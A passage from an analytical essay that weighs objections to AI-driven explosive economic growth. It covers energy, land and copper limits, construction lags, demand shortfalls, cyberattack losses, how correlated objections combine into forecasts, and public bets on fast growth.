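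*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

Researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing an AI model, and most of the rest is computing. As a rough estimate from Benjamin Jones's formula, progress would be about 1.4 times as fast if AI did 46% of all the human work for free and σ were 0.5. If AI did all of it for free, progress would still be only 2.25 times as fast, unless AI also made better use of the computers. It may already be doing so, since Cunningham and colleagues cite a test of research decisions in which an Anthropic model beat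 human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. Choosing better experiments reduces the number a laboratory has to run, but each one still takes as long as before.

The largest advances came in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post on LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record was four in a year. The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, was resolved in November.

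This result counts against the first version of the objection. Mathematicians had worked on these problems for decades, and their slow progress suggested that few easy discoveries were left, yet a different kind of researcher could make many of the remaining discoveries. Economists who infer a low r from the record of human research could be making the same mistake in other fields.

It has much less bearing on the second version. Mathematicians need no laboratories, patients or materials, and a computer can check many proofs within minutes. Jones's model predicts enormous gains in this kind of field. Mathematical results also contribute little to GWP directly, since few industries would use a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

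None of these three cases involves experiments on the physical world. The Insilico trial is more typical of research that does: AI found the drug, but testing it in patients will take as long as usual. Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity for new drugs was already falling before AI, by 3.5% a year from 1970 to 2015. AI might reverse this by picking candidates that fail less often, which would save more time than designing them faster, but finding out will take several years of trial results.

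### Growth without new ideas

Growth might continue even if research stalled completely. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation with digital workers, technology stays constant and output grows because investment adds workers and machines together. That is the main reason they consider this objection weak. It also matters for the table of waiting times above, because a rapid build-up of digital workers could start an economy at 20% a year instead of 5%.

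The reply depends on when research stalls. If it stalls before AI can do most jobs, there are no digital workers to add. If it stalls later, the timing still affects their price. If hardware costs have kept halving every two and a half years since 2023, a digital worker now costs around $16,000, close to the $15,000 that a normal saving rate can support. If research stopped today, the price would stay near that level. Digital workers would then be too expensive if AI turned out to need ten times as much computing as the brain estimate assumes, whereas continued progress in chips would make up that difference in a little over eight years.

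Most of the economy's growth could then come from copying what already works. The obstacles to research in Jones's clinical trial example and Bloom's corn yield example would hardly matter, because a second factory needs no new discovery, though it still needs a site, a power supply, steel and copper.

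## Physical inputs and bottlenecks not yet identified

Copying a factory doubles output only if the copy has all the same inputs. If investment doubles an economy's machines and digital workers but not its land or energy, output less than doubles. In that case β, the returns to accumulable inputs, falls below 1.

How far β falls depends on how much the missing inputs matter. When σ is 1, β equals 1 minus the share of income that goes to owners of fixed inputs, meaning inputs nobody can add to. With r at 0.32, that share would have to exceed 32% to stop growth from accelerating. Owners of land, oil and minerals receive perhaps a tenth of world income today, well below that threshold. Fixed inputs limit growth more when σ is below 1. If they make up 5% of costs, the formula for fixed effort limits output to 20 times today's level at σ = 0.5 and 3.6 times at σ = 0.3. Even a cheap input can therefore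 block explosive growth if its supply is fixed and nothing can replace it.

### Energy, land and minerals

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that sunlight reaching the Earth leaves room for about a thousandfold increase in world energy use, but the correct figure is more than 8,000-fold. They put sunlight at 44,000 trillion watts and energy use at 40 trillion, whereas the Earth intercepts about 174,000 trillion watts and energy use averages about 20 trillion. *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, published by Down To Earth, reports that the world used 28,200 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, which works out to 3.2 trillion of those 20 trillion watts. The corrected figure fits a statement elsewhere in Erdil and Besiroglu's paper that people use around 0.01% of incoming sunlight.

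Most of that sunlight is hard to use, though. Nearly half never reaches the ground, and most of the rest falls on oceans. Covering 1% of the world's land with solar panels that are 20% efficient would produce about 55 trillion watts, not quite three times today's energy use. Producing a hundred times today's energy would take more than a third of all land. Nuclear power needs far less space, but if it supplied that much energy, its heat would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Supplying a thousand times today's energy would add more than 10°C. Without big gains in efficiency, a hundredfold increase is therefore a more realistic limit on Earth than a thousandfold one.

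Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that cities and other built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land. That leaves room for a 67-fold increase, which they round to a hundredfold, though building on all of it would replace nearly every farm and forest. But the economy could grow without using that much land, because builders can make buildings taller and digital workers don't need housing.

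Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that even if resource use had to rise in step with output, a hundredfold expansion would permit explosive growth as long as the transition to full automation took 20 years or less. However, a hundredfold expansion spread evenly over 20 years gives growth of 26% a year, which is slightly too slow to count as explosive. A 67-fold expansion would have to happen within 16 years to qualify.

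They don't estimate how much room mineral supplies leave for growth. In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu proposes three conditions that a resource must meet to limit growth: the economy can't do without it, even advanced technology can't easily replace it, and no effort could raise its supply about tenfold. Copper clearly meets the first condition. Mines produce about 23 million tonnes a year, and the reserves that companies could profitably mine today hold about 980 million tonnes. If production grew by 30% a year, those reserves would last ten years instead of more than forty. Including the other deposits that geologists know about or expect to find would bring the total to roughly 5 billion tonnes, which would last about sixteen years at that growth rate.

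Copper meets the other two conditions less well. Aluminum already replaces it in most overhead power lines, scrap supplies part of demand, and higher prices make poor deposits worth mining. But a new mine often takes more than a decade to go from discovery to production, so a copper shortage could slow growth for years even if copper never runs out.

### The limits of physics

The laws of physics allow for far more digital workers than there are people. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that computers on Earth could in principle perform 10^40 operations a year, enough for 10^17 digital workers, or more than ten million times the world's population. Running that many on all the sunlight that reaches Earth would require them to be about twelve times as energy-efficient as the human brain. But even if each used 20 watts, about as much as the brain, a thousandth of that sunlight could power about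 9 trillion, or a thousand for every person alive.

Thinking uses little energy compared with making and moving things. World energy use comes to about 2,400 watts per person, more than a hundred times what the brain needs. If every digital worker needed that much for machines, materials and transport, sunlight would limit growth to an 8,000-fold increase, which an economy growing 30% a year would reach in 34 years. Physical limits therefore rule out a century of such growth on Earth unless the energy needed per unit of output keeps falling, but they are no reason to doubt that it could last a decade or two.

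### How fast people can build

An economy can be far below its ceiling and still grow slowly, because power stations, chip factories and transmission lines take time to build. Erdil and Besiroglu respond that China's growth of about 15% in its best years was already half of the 30% that explosive growth requires, and they argue that another doubling is not out of reach when AI can help with the building. But China stopped well short of 30% even with foreign technology to copy and millions of farm workers to move into factories. So did the United States, which grew 17 to 19% a year from 1941 to 1943 by putting idle factories and unemployed people to work on war production.

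Erdil and Besiroglu treat the lag between saving and finished investment as a minor drag. In their model, if the lag averages L years and the economy would grow at a rate g₀ without it, the growth rate is

g = [√(1 + 4·g₀·L) − 1] / (2L)

The table applies this to an economy that would otherwise grow at 30% a year. The last column gives the saving rate needed to restore 30% growth, assuming 20% would be enough without the lag.

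| Average lag | Growth rate | Saving rate needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 20% |
| 1 year | 24% | 26% |
| 2 years | 21% | 32% |
| 5 years | 16% | 50% |
| 10 years | 13% | 80% |

For an economy near the threshold, a two-year lag determines whether growth counts as explosive. With a ten-year lag, typical for a US transmission line including permits, explosive growth would require people to save four fifths of their income. Chips take much less time to make than power lines, and most of the investment in the model goes to digital workers, so the average lag could be short if power is available for the chips.

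The International Energy Agency (IEA) examined that problem in its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that data centers used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and that the agency expects their use to double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, growing about 15% a year. Companies spent $565 billion on data centers in 2025. An industry with almost unlimited access to money is increasing its power use at about China's peak growth rate.

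The agency blames both the grids and a shortage of equipment. Planned data centers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would draw far more power than local grids can now supply at their peak, though developers will not build all of them. Advanced chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment are scarce, and the agency expects these shortages to last for years. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, a renewable power plant takes one to five years to build, and transmission projects can take three to five times as long. Some developers have installed jet engines on site to generate electricity, but turbine blades are also running short.

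AI capacity is growing much faster than electricity use. The number of servers with AI chips has risen 18-fold since 2020, or roughly 70% a year, and the capacity of 93 large AI sites that the IEA tracks rose from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years. One industry can expand this fast when it can outbid others for equipment. Data centers use less than 2% of the world's electricity, so they can take a larger share of turbines and transformers without other industries shrinking much. The economy as a whole can't grow by taking equipment from other industries. If electricity use rose in proportion to output, 30% economic growth would take about 8,500 extra terawatt-hours in the first year, almost eight times the 1,100 a year that the IEA expects the world to add.

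Output may not need that much electricity, but current trends give little support for this. Down To Earth reports that electricity demand grew faster than the world economy in 2024 and that the IEA expects this to continue until 2030. Total energy demand is growing more slowly, because much of the new electricity replaces fuel that people used to burn in cars and boilers.

Solar power is better evidence for fast building. It has grown about tenfold in ten years, or 26% a year. Factories turn out identical panels, and crews can install them in many places at once. Waits elsewhere are sometimes longer than the work itself takes. A manufacturer can make a large transformer in months, but a buyer may wait years because of a backlog of orders. More factories and workers would shorten that wait, and robots could do the workers' jobs. Concrete would still need about four weeks to reach its design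 strength, but no unavoidable step of this kind is long enough to rule out growth of 30% a year. Build times are therefore most likely to delay the start of explosive growth, or to hold the first several years to double-digit growth, while the economy expands the industries that supply all the others.

### Estimating the risk of an unknown bottleneck

People can measure these known candidates and plan around them. It is harder to estimate the chance of a bottleneck that nobody has thought of. Erdil and Besiroglu try to estimate it from history. By their count, world economic growth has risen by about 1.5 orders of magnitude (roughly thirtyfold) since the agricultural era, and one new bottleneck appeared during that rise, when population stopped growing in response to income.

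To turn this into a probability, they use a version of Laplace's rule, an old formula for predicting events from a short record. If something has happened k times over a stretch of length T, the chance that it happens at least once in a further stretch of length T′ is

1 − 1/(1 + T′/T)^k

Length here means orders of magnitude of growth rather than years. A rise from 3% to 30% is one order of magnitude, so T′ is 1. With T at 1.5 and k at 1, the chance of a new bottleneck before growth becomes explosive is 1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5), or 40%.

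This estimate changes a great deal with small changes in how one reads the past.

| Reading of the past | Chance of a new bottleneck |
|---|---|
| One bottleneck in 1.5 orders of magnitude | 40% |
| One in 2 orders (growth rose from 0.03% to 3%) | 33% |
| One in 3 orders (growth rose from 0.003% to 3%) | 25% |
| Two in 1.5 orders | 64% |

The 40% estimate also depends on the formula above, which assumes in advance that bottlenecks are more likely to be rare than common. If every frequency is equally likely at the outset, the same single event gives 64%. Even under the original assumption, one event leaves the frequency very uncertain. Its 90% range runs from one bottleneck in about 29 orders of magnitude to two per order of magnitude, and the chance of meeting one before growth reaches 30% then ranges from 3% to 86%. The 40% is best read as meaning that history neither rules out an unknown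 bottleneck nor makes one nearly certain.

Even if a bottleneck appears, it may not keep growth below the threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu lower their estimate for this reason. They think β is well above 0.68 today, and that a rush to add digital workers could bring some years of explosive growth before the new limit took effect. They rate this whole family of objections, including land and energy, as unlikely to block explosive growth, by which they mean a probability of 10 to 33%.

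In the debate with Besiroglu, Clancy predicts "a billion little bottlenecks" and doubts that there will be one decisive obstacle. Many of these bottlenecks, he says, are visible only to people who do the work. His examples include the season that crops take to grow and the limited hours people have each day for films and games. He also points to competition in which rival advertisers or political parties all hire better AI and none of them gains. Clancy accepts that none of these bottlenecks would stop explosive growth alone, but he expects them to do so together.

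In the growth formulas, if one bottleneck keeps 3% of tasks with humans, σ is 0.3 and workers move to those tasks, automating the rest still raises output about 150-fold. If ten unrelated bottlenecks each keep 3% of tasks with humans, together they keep about 26%, and output rises less than sevenfold. Spread over ten years, these increases amount to growth of 65% and 21% a year. Someone looking for one big obstacle would therefore underestimate the threat from small ones, provided that the small ones last and affect different tasks.

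### Steady growth through earlier revolutions

The past 150 years give another reason for caution. Electricity, modern chemistry, cars and computers all changed how people live and work, yet income per person in the United States kept growing at about 2% a year. Clancy points out that these revolutions aren't visible in a chart of economic growth, and that developers increased the computation used to train AI systems about 100-million-fold in the decade before 2023 without any visible effect on growth.

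Laplace's rule in its original form gives a rough estimate. After four technologies without an acceleration, the chance that the next one brings an acceleration is 1 in 6. If the list starts with the steam engine, which did come with an acceleration, the chance is 2 in 7. Either number would be a reasonable starting point for a technology we knew nothing else about.

Erdil and Besiroglu agree that most technologies will not cause explosive growth, including nuclear fusion, even if it became cheap. But they argue that AI that can do all human work would make it possible to accumulate labor, which no earlier technology has done.

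Clancy answers that machines have been replacing people for a long time. Cranes replaced dockworkers, and calculators replaced rooms full of clerks. Firms could build as many of these machines as they wanted, and displaced workers moved to other jobs, but growth stayed the same. This is strong evidence that partial automation at the historical pace does not speed up growth. It is much weaker evidence about full automation, which has never happened. Besiroglu agrees that explosive growth probably requires automation to speed up or become complete, and argues that AI makes this possible because one system can take over many tasks at once.

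Growth could also have stayed steady even if each technology had a large effect. In Jones and Tonetti's model, most productivity growth since 1950 would have disappeared without further automation. Electricity and computers may have kept growth at 2% while research got harder, in which case their contribution isn't visible in the chart's flat line.

### Benjamin Jones's review

Part of Davidson's case was that growth had already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%. In his 2021 review of the study, *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, Benjamin Jones objects that this ratio depends almost entirely on the earlier number. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. The historical record firmly supports a rise of about three percentage points, but it contains nothing like the 27-point rise that would take growth from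 3% to 30%.

Davidson replied with an imaginary argument between two economists in 1600. One notes that growth has already risen from 0.03% to 0.3% and refuses to rule out another tenfold rise. The other says that history supports an increase of only 0.3 percentage points and that 3% growth would be absurd because the economy would double every 25 years. Growth did later reach about 3%, so unprecedented growth rates can occur. But Davidson chose the example knowing the outcome, and he agrees that it doesn't show that 30% growth is possible.

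Jones also points out that after 25 years of 30% growth, people would be about 700 times as rich (he rounds this to 1,000), while average income in the United States today is only about 100 times the level at which people starve. He finds it hard to imagine society inventing and installing so much in a generation. Davidson answers that much of the progress before 1500 fed a larger population instead of making people richer, so income understates it. He prefers to describe ten years of 30% growth as roughly a century of recent progress. Jones concedes that a limited period of such growth, such as a decade, is more plausible than sustained growth, which would make people 250 billion times as rich in a century. A decade would still count as explosive growth under Erdil and Besiroglu's definition, which requires only a single year above 30%.

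Jones's strongest point is that some tasks can be automated but would not improve with more machines. Self-driving cars could replace every driver, but adding another million would not shorten trips across town and might worsen traffic. To make travel much better, someone has to invent a faster way to travel and build it everywhere. Jones thinks the same holds for mending a broken bone or eating a good meal. In the formulas for partial automation, the output of an automated task can grow without limit, so they leave out this problem. If a task's output can't keep growing, the task limits total output even when it is fully automated.

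Like Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson suggests that AI could first give everyone what the rich already have. World output per person was about $10,000 a year, and some people consumed goods worth more than $1 million. Raising everyone to that level would multiply output a hundredfold, and doing so in 18 years would require growth of almost 30% a year. He claims this would need little new infrastructure, which is hard to accept because it would take a huge amount of construction for eight billion people to live in large houses and fly often. Some luxuries, such as a quiet beach, also lose their value when everyone has them. Jones objects that poor countries already have access to modern technology and often fail to use it because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights. Davidson replies that a lack of skills also keeps countries poor, and that AI could supply skills directly. This reply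 has some support, since skilled workers who move to poor countries usually still earn high salaries there.

### Would anyone buy the output?

One way to test the worry about unknown bottlenecks is to check which objections have appeared since 2023 and how serious they are. In September 2026, Moll and Imas listed five conditions for double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years. Two have no direct counterpart among Erdil and Besiroglu's nine objections: somebody has to buy the extra output, and AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much of the economy's value.

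Demand could fall short because people can't afford to buy more or because they don't want to. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) models the first case. A firm replaces workers with AI to cut costs. Those workers then spend less, so other firms lose sales and replace workers to cut their own costs. Each decision makes sense for the firm, but together they shrink the market. The best-paid fifth of Americans do about 59% of the country's consumer spending, and many of them do office work that AI can take over, so their lost income would reduce spending disproportionately.

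New jobs have the opposite effect. In the model, labor's share of income can hold steady, settle at a lower level or collapse toward zero, depending on how fast AI improves, how fast firms adopt it and how fast new human tasks appear. Chen calls the paper a stress test, not a forecast. The proof in its main text does not establish the boundary between settling at a lower level and collapsing. Its stated conclusion is that the economy is stable when displacement is weak, but in its formula, stronger displacement makes the economy more stable.

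Suppose workers spend 80% of their income and owners of capital spend 20%. If labor's share of income falls from 60% to 30%, consumption falls from 56% of output to 38%. Firms will cut production unless other spending makes up the difference, equal to 18% of output. Investment could do this. Explosive growth requires a lot of saving and investment, and lower consumption would free up resources to build chips, robots and power plants. But firms invest only if they expect to have customers later, and in a slump they may not expect them.

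Governments can also replace lost income. The United States sent households about $800 billion in direct payments in 2020 and 2021, starting within weeks of the first pandemic closures. A government in a booming AI economy would have far more to tax. Lost income could therefore cause a deep recession and delay growth by several years, but it would block growth permanently only if governments left most people without income for decades while factories stood idle. Chen's other worry, "Ghost GDP," is that output grows faster than wages. That would be bad for workers, but it could happen during explosive growth.

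The economist Diane Coyle argues in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) that growth comes from meeting needs that people still have, and that solved problems stop contributing to it. European scribes produced perhaps 50,000 manuscripts a year before Gutenberg, and printers were making millions of books a year within half a century of his press. Between the mid-19th and late 20th centuries, the work needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to less than half a second. Yet printing is now about 0.5% of the British economy and electricity generation about 2%. Coyle expects whatever AI makes cheap to become a small share of the economy too.

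This explains why AI services may end up as a small part of GWP, but not why GWP would grow slowly. Lighting shrank as a share of spending because people found other things to buy. A lack of wants would keep growth below 30% only if people stopped wanting more of anything machines can provide. People with a hundred times the average income show little sign of this, and a hundredfold rise allows 17 years of growth at 30% a year. Coyle's prediction that value will shift to human relationships and handmade goods is a stronger objection, but it is a version of the older one that customers will want people to do some of the work.

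### Losses from cyberattacks

AI helps attackers find and exploit flaws in software. The Jakarta Post's *Fridge hacks and finance attacks flag AI insecurity* (2026) describes a few days around the start of November in which attackers carried out the largest cyber theft in history, hacked Ukraine's air defense alerts and shut down supermarket freezers across Europe. It says economists still tend to treat hacking as a problem for individual firms. AI-assisted hackers broke into more than 100 companies' websites within weeks this fall, according to *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026).

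Losses from cyberattacks would have to be enormous to matter for explosive growth. Losing 5% of output every year makes the world 5% poorer but leaves its growth rate unchanged, so losses lower growth only while their share of output is rising. Suppose AI would otherwise raise output by 35% a year for ten years. Cyberattacks would have to destroy 31% of output in the tenth year to bring average growth below 30%, and 93% to bring it down to 3%.

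Current estimates are far below that. Marginal Revolution's *How much will cybersecurity costs rise?* (2026) cites a partial estimate that AI will add $100 billion a year to the world's cyber costs, an increase of 20%. That implies a total of about $600 billion, or 0.5% of GWP. Marginal Revolution's *Numbers, numbers, numbers* (2026) reports that the insurer Munich Re expects the cyber insurance market to grow from nearly $15 billion to about $28 billion by 2030, which suggests that insurers expect losses to rise, but not explosively. Some industry estimates put current losses in the trillions, but even $5 trillion would be only about 4% of GWP. Because current losses are uncertain, *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) argues that risk assessors need to measure them better before deciding how large an increase from AI would be severe.

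Averages are a poor guide to the damage from a single attack that disables many systems at once. The International Monetary Fund warns that banks, energy companies and telecommunications firms share the same cloud services and software, so one flaw could disrupt all of them and set off a financial crisis (Republic World's *IMF Warns AI-Driven Cyber Threats Could Destabilise Global Financial Markets*). An attack would have to stop the entire world economy for about two weeks to reduce one year's growth from 35% to 30%. Growth would rebound the next year unless attacks continued or did lasting damage.

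Defenders can use AI too. CSIS's *Who Pays?* reports that large technology companies using Anthropic's Mythos model found previously unknown flaws five to ten times as fast as before, and more than 10,000 within a month of its release. The danger is greatest while attackers can exploit flaws faster than companies can repair them. The chief executive of UPS said that a repair used to take about seven days, which is now too long. If attackers remain faster, the greater harm may come from caution, because firms that fear attacks will disconnect systems and refuse to let AI agents act alone. This slows adoption in the same way as unsolved alignment.

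### Do new objections keep appearing?

Neither new objection seems strong enough to keep growth below 30% by itself, and both work largely through channels already on the list. This is mildly reassuring about objections not yet identified, because if serious obstacles were easy to overlook, three more years of argument and much better AI might have revealed at least one.

The number of missing objections is harder to judge. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next, and the same method works for lists of objections. Erdil and Besiroglu list nine objections, and Moll and Imas list five, about three of which are also on the first list. This gives an estimated total of 9 × 5 / 3, or 15. The two lists together contain 11 different objections, which leaves four unidentified. But Erdil and Besiroglu also briefly discuss whether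 anyone would want what digital workers produce. If that counts as a match with Moll and Imas's list, the estimated total falls to about 11, with only one unidentified. Economists also read each other's work, so their lists overlap more than independent lists would, which makes the estimate too low.

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that a world with billions of capable digital workers would be unusually good at getting around obstacles. There is some historical support for this. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat within decades, because farmers relied on limited deposits of nitrate for fertilizer. Fifteen years later, a German factory was making fertilizer from nitrogen in the air. Besiroglu gives the example of rocket engineers, who usually launch one rocket, study what went wrong and try again the next year. He argues that a richer society could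 launch a hundred different designs at once and learn much of the same in a single round.

This reply is as general as the objection it answers, and Clancy calls many such proposals speculative. More thinking helps most when a problem has an undiscovered solution, and less when the obstacle is time, space or a need for new evidence. In his review, Jones imagines an AI system that needs a larger particle collider to choose between two theories. It would have to wait for the collider however clever it was. The reply also depends on digital workers already existing in large numbers. An early bottleneck in the supply of chips, electricity or robots would limit the number of those workers.

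## How the objections combine into a forecast

Erdil and Besiroglu think each objection alone is unlikely to block explosive growth. Yet they give explosive growth this century only about even odds, even if AI can do most tasks. These judgments are compatible because any one objection could be enough to prevent such growth, so many small risks can add up to a large one. The combined risk depends on whether the objections tend to be right or wrong together.

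### How small risks add up

Suppose there are five objections, each with a 15% chance of blocking explosive growth. If they are independent, the chance that none of them blocks it is 0.85 to the fifth power, or 44%. If either all of them block it or none does, that chance is 85%. If at most one of them can block it, the chance is 25%.

Objections that share a cause are usually partly correlated. Suppose there is a 20% chance that intelligence has little economic value. In that case, each objection has a 55% chance of blocking explosive growth; otherwise, each has a 5% chance. Each objection still has a 15% chance overall, but the chance that none succeeds is now 62%.

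Several objections depend on the same condition, a low σ, to have much effect. In all of them, people keep some tasks because customers want a person, the law requires one, firms distrust AI or machines can't do the last physical jobs. If people keep a quarter of tasks and workers can move to them, output rises almost sixfold at σ = 0.2 and about a hundredfold at σ = 0.7. Any of these obstacles could keep growth below the threshold at the lower value, but probably none could at the higher one.

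Erdil and Besiroglu think the most plausible shared cause is how much large numbers of highly intelligent AI systems can achieve by working on a problem in parallel for a long time. If these systems can achieve a lot, they will find ways around many different bottlenecks. If they can achieve little, the objections reinforce each other, because investors earn less from AI and pay for less automation, governments give up less by restricting it, and developers feel less urgency about alignment.

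One obstacle can also cause another. A visible AI accident could lead to strict laws, and local opposition to data centers makes power scarcer. In other cases, one obstacle makes another less likely. A legal limit on training gives researchers more time to solve alignment, and slow automation gives utilities more time to build power stations. Links of this second kind make it less likely that several objections succeed together, which raises the chance that at least one does.

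Multiplying probabilities also misses obstacles that block explosive growth only in combination. Suppose AI would otherwise raise output a hundredfold in ten years, or 58% a year. If protected jobs cut the gain to twentyfold, growth is still 35% a year. If slow adoption instead spreads the full gain over 17 years, growth is 31%. Growth remains explosive in either case, but if both happen it falls to 19%. Forecasters therefore overestimate the chance of explosive growth when they rate each objection by whether it would succeed alone. Treating related objections as independent leads to the opposite error.

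### The odds that Erdil and Besiroglu give

Erdil and Besiroglu attach percentages to their ratings. They use "unlikely" (10 to 33%) for regulation, scarce inputs, slow automation, unsolved alignment and faulty statistics. They use "very unlikely" (1 to 10%) for harder research, a preference for human providers, the record of past technologies and physical limits.

Erdil and Besiroglu don't combine these ratings into a total, but the middle of each range gives a rough one. The chance that none of the nine objections succeeds would be 24% if they were independent and 79% if they overlapped as much as possible. Erdil and Besiroglu's own conclusion, that explosive growth is "about as likely as not", means 33 to 66% on their scale, which lies between those two figures. Leaving out the objection about faulty statistics, which would hide explosive growth without preventing it, raises the figure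 for independent objections to 30%.

They also call any probability of explosive growth below 20% unreasonably low, given AI that can do most or all tasks. Their own ratings don't fully support that minimum. If every objection is assigned the top of its probability range and the objections are independent, the chance of explosive growth is 9%, before counting obstacles that matter only in combination. A skeptic could therefore accept every rating and still arrive at a probability below 20%, though only by treating the objections as more independent than they probably are.

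Their paper gives even odds in the introduction to widespread automation followed by explosive growth, but in the discussion it gives them to explosive growth if suitable AI arrives this century. Both estimates can be right only if that AI is very likely to arrive. For example, an 80% chance of the AI and a 60% chance of explosive growth given the AI give a 48% chance of both.

### Davidson's estimates

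Davidson gives two probabilities of explosive growth this century, neither of which assumes that advanced AI arrives. In his main text he gives a probability of more than 10%. He gets this by multiplying a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one third that it then causes explosive growth. In an appendix he gives a central estimate of about 30% for a stricter outcome, in which output per person grows by more than 30% a year for over ten years. He adds that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%.

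Erdil and Besiroglu report Davidson's 30% as conditional on advanced AI, which makes him sound more skeptical than he was. If explosive growth requires such AI, it must be more likely given the AI than it is overall. The estimate does assume that civilization doesn't collapse, as Davidson explained in reply to a reader's comment. If AI reshapes society in a way that prevents growth, he counts that as an unanticipated bottleneck.

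His other appendix estimates are about 8% for a long period of growth between 5 and 30%, 25% for growth near its recent rate, and 40% for slower growth. He finds six of the objections partially convincing, including limits to automation and diminishing returns to research, and together they make him less confident in explosive growth. He made these estimates in 2021, before ChatGPT. AI's progress since then is a reason to raise the chance that advanced AI arrives in time, but a much weaker reason to change the chance that such AI causes explosive growth.

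Davidson also tried forecasting from the historical record alone. His colleague David Roodman had fitted a curve to 12,000 years of world output, which gave a median date of around 2043 for explosive growth. But the curve also implied that growth should have reached about 7% by 2019, which it hadn't. Davidson's alternative starts from the actual growth rate and, as output rises, changes it by amounts drawn at random from the past. It gave a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036, a 50% chance by 2093 and a 15% chance that it never happens. He doesn't take the exact numbers seriously, but the comparison shows that a reasonable change in method can move the median date by half a century.

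### Five assumptions that must all hold

Moll and Imas start from the opposite end and ask what double-digit growth in advanced economies would require within 10 to 15 years. They list five assumptions that must all hold:

1. AI automates work quickly throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of shifting to things that still need human labor or scarce materials.
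3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

They believe an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, and they show that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion in output too. Their baseline forecast is still only 4 to 5% growth, though that would be at least double the recent US rate.

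A list of assumptions that must all hold can make an outcome look less likely than it is. If each of the five had a 60% chance and they were independent, all five would hold only 8% of the time. If they were perfectly correlated, all five would hold 60% of the time. These assumptions are clearly related. Automation throughout the economy would include much of research, and a booming economy would give firms a reason to invest. The fifth may not be necessary, since Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation with digital workers reaches 30% growth without any technological progress. The case for 4 to 5% growth depends mainly on the first two assumptions, where the evidence on adoption and weak links is strongest.

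Moll and Imas also recommend first asking how much richer people expect to be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. Over 15 years, growth of 4.7% a year doubles income, 16.6% multiplies it by ten, and 30% multiplies it by about 51. US output per person is roughly $90,000 a year, so a tenfold rise would take it to $900,000.

This is a good check on casual forecasts, because annual growth of 16.6% sounds far more modest than a tenfold rise. But growth would probably speed up gradually. If US growth started at 2% and rose by the same amount each year, a tenfold rise in 15 years would require growth of about 32% in the last year. A person who finds the tenfold rise plausible is close to predicting explosive growth for the United States. The exercise clarifies the size of a forecast but doesn't establish how likely it is, because our sense of what is plausible comes from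 economies in which labor could not be accumulated.

### Betting on fast growth

Moll has also bet on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out terms agreed on August 15 and 16. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Moll staked $40,000 against it, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000.

The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter through the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above its previous peak. The peak is the highest quarterly figure recorded at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population.

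At odds of four to one, the fast-growth side profits on average if its chance of winning is above 20%, and the other side profits if it is below. Both sides may hold beliefs quite far from this break-even point. Money would probably also matter less to the winners if fast growth made the country much richer, because the stakes rise with inflation but not with average income. If a dollar were then worth half as much to the bettors, the break-even chance would be one third. This matters less for MacAskill, who will give any winnings to charity.

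Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the disagreement genuine and important, and would side with Moll. One reason for the opposite view, given in MacAskill's published work, is the roughly even chance that AI software research will accelerate by itself once AI does all of it.

*Economists, mobilize*, an essay published in July by a former economist, makes another argument for fast growth. It contends that labor markets and economy-wide adoption matter mainly because they affect how much AI companies may soon be able to produce. If so, economists should study how quickly those companies can replace their own workers with machines, and slow adoption in hospitals and schools would matter less.

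If the rest of the US economy grew by 2%, a few AI companies would have to add about 13% of GDP, or roughly $4 trillion, in one year for this to win the bet. That is about 50 times Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of October. They would need power, equipment and customers to build and sell that much, so the obstacles outside the companies would still apply.

Earlier bets used the full 30% threshold. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, bet Ted Sanders that gross world product or world energy use would exceed 130% of its previous peak in some year before 2043. He then made a similar bet on gross world product alone with the economist Bryan Caplan. *Explosive Growth Bet*, on Caplan's Bet On It, gives both sides' reasons. Barnett argues that companies can copy software and build computers much faster than people can raise children. Caplan expects hundreds of bottlenecks and considers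 the political ones insurmountable. They bet shares of a stock index fund because a fixed sum of money would be trivial if Barnett won.

Barnett's bets also had odds of four to one, so the same break-even chance of 20% applies to 30% growth worldwide by 2043 and to 15% growth in the United States by 2033. These are quite different events, which suggests that the odds probably reflect what two sides could agree on more than a careful estimate.

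### What surveys and models predict

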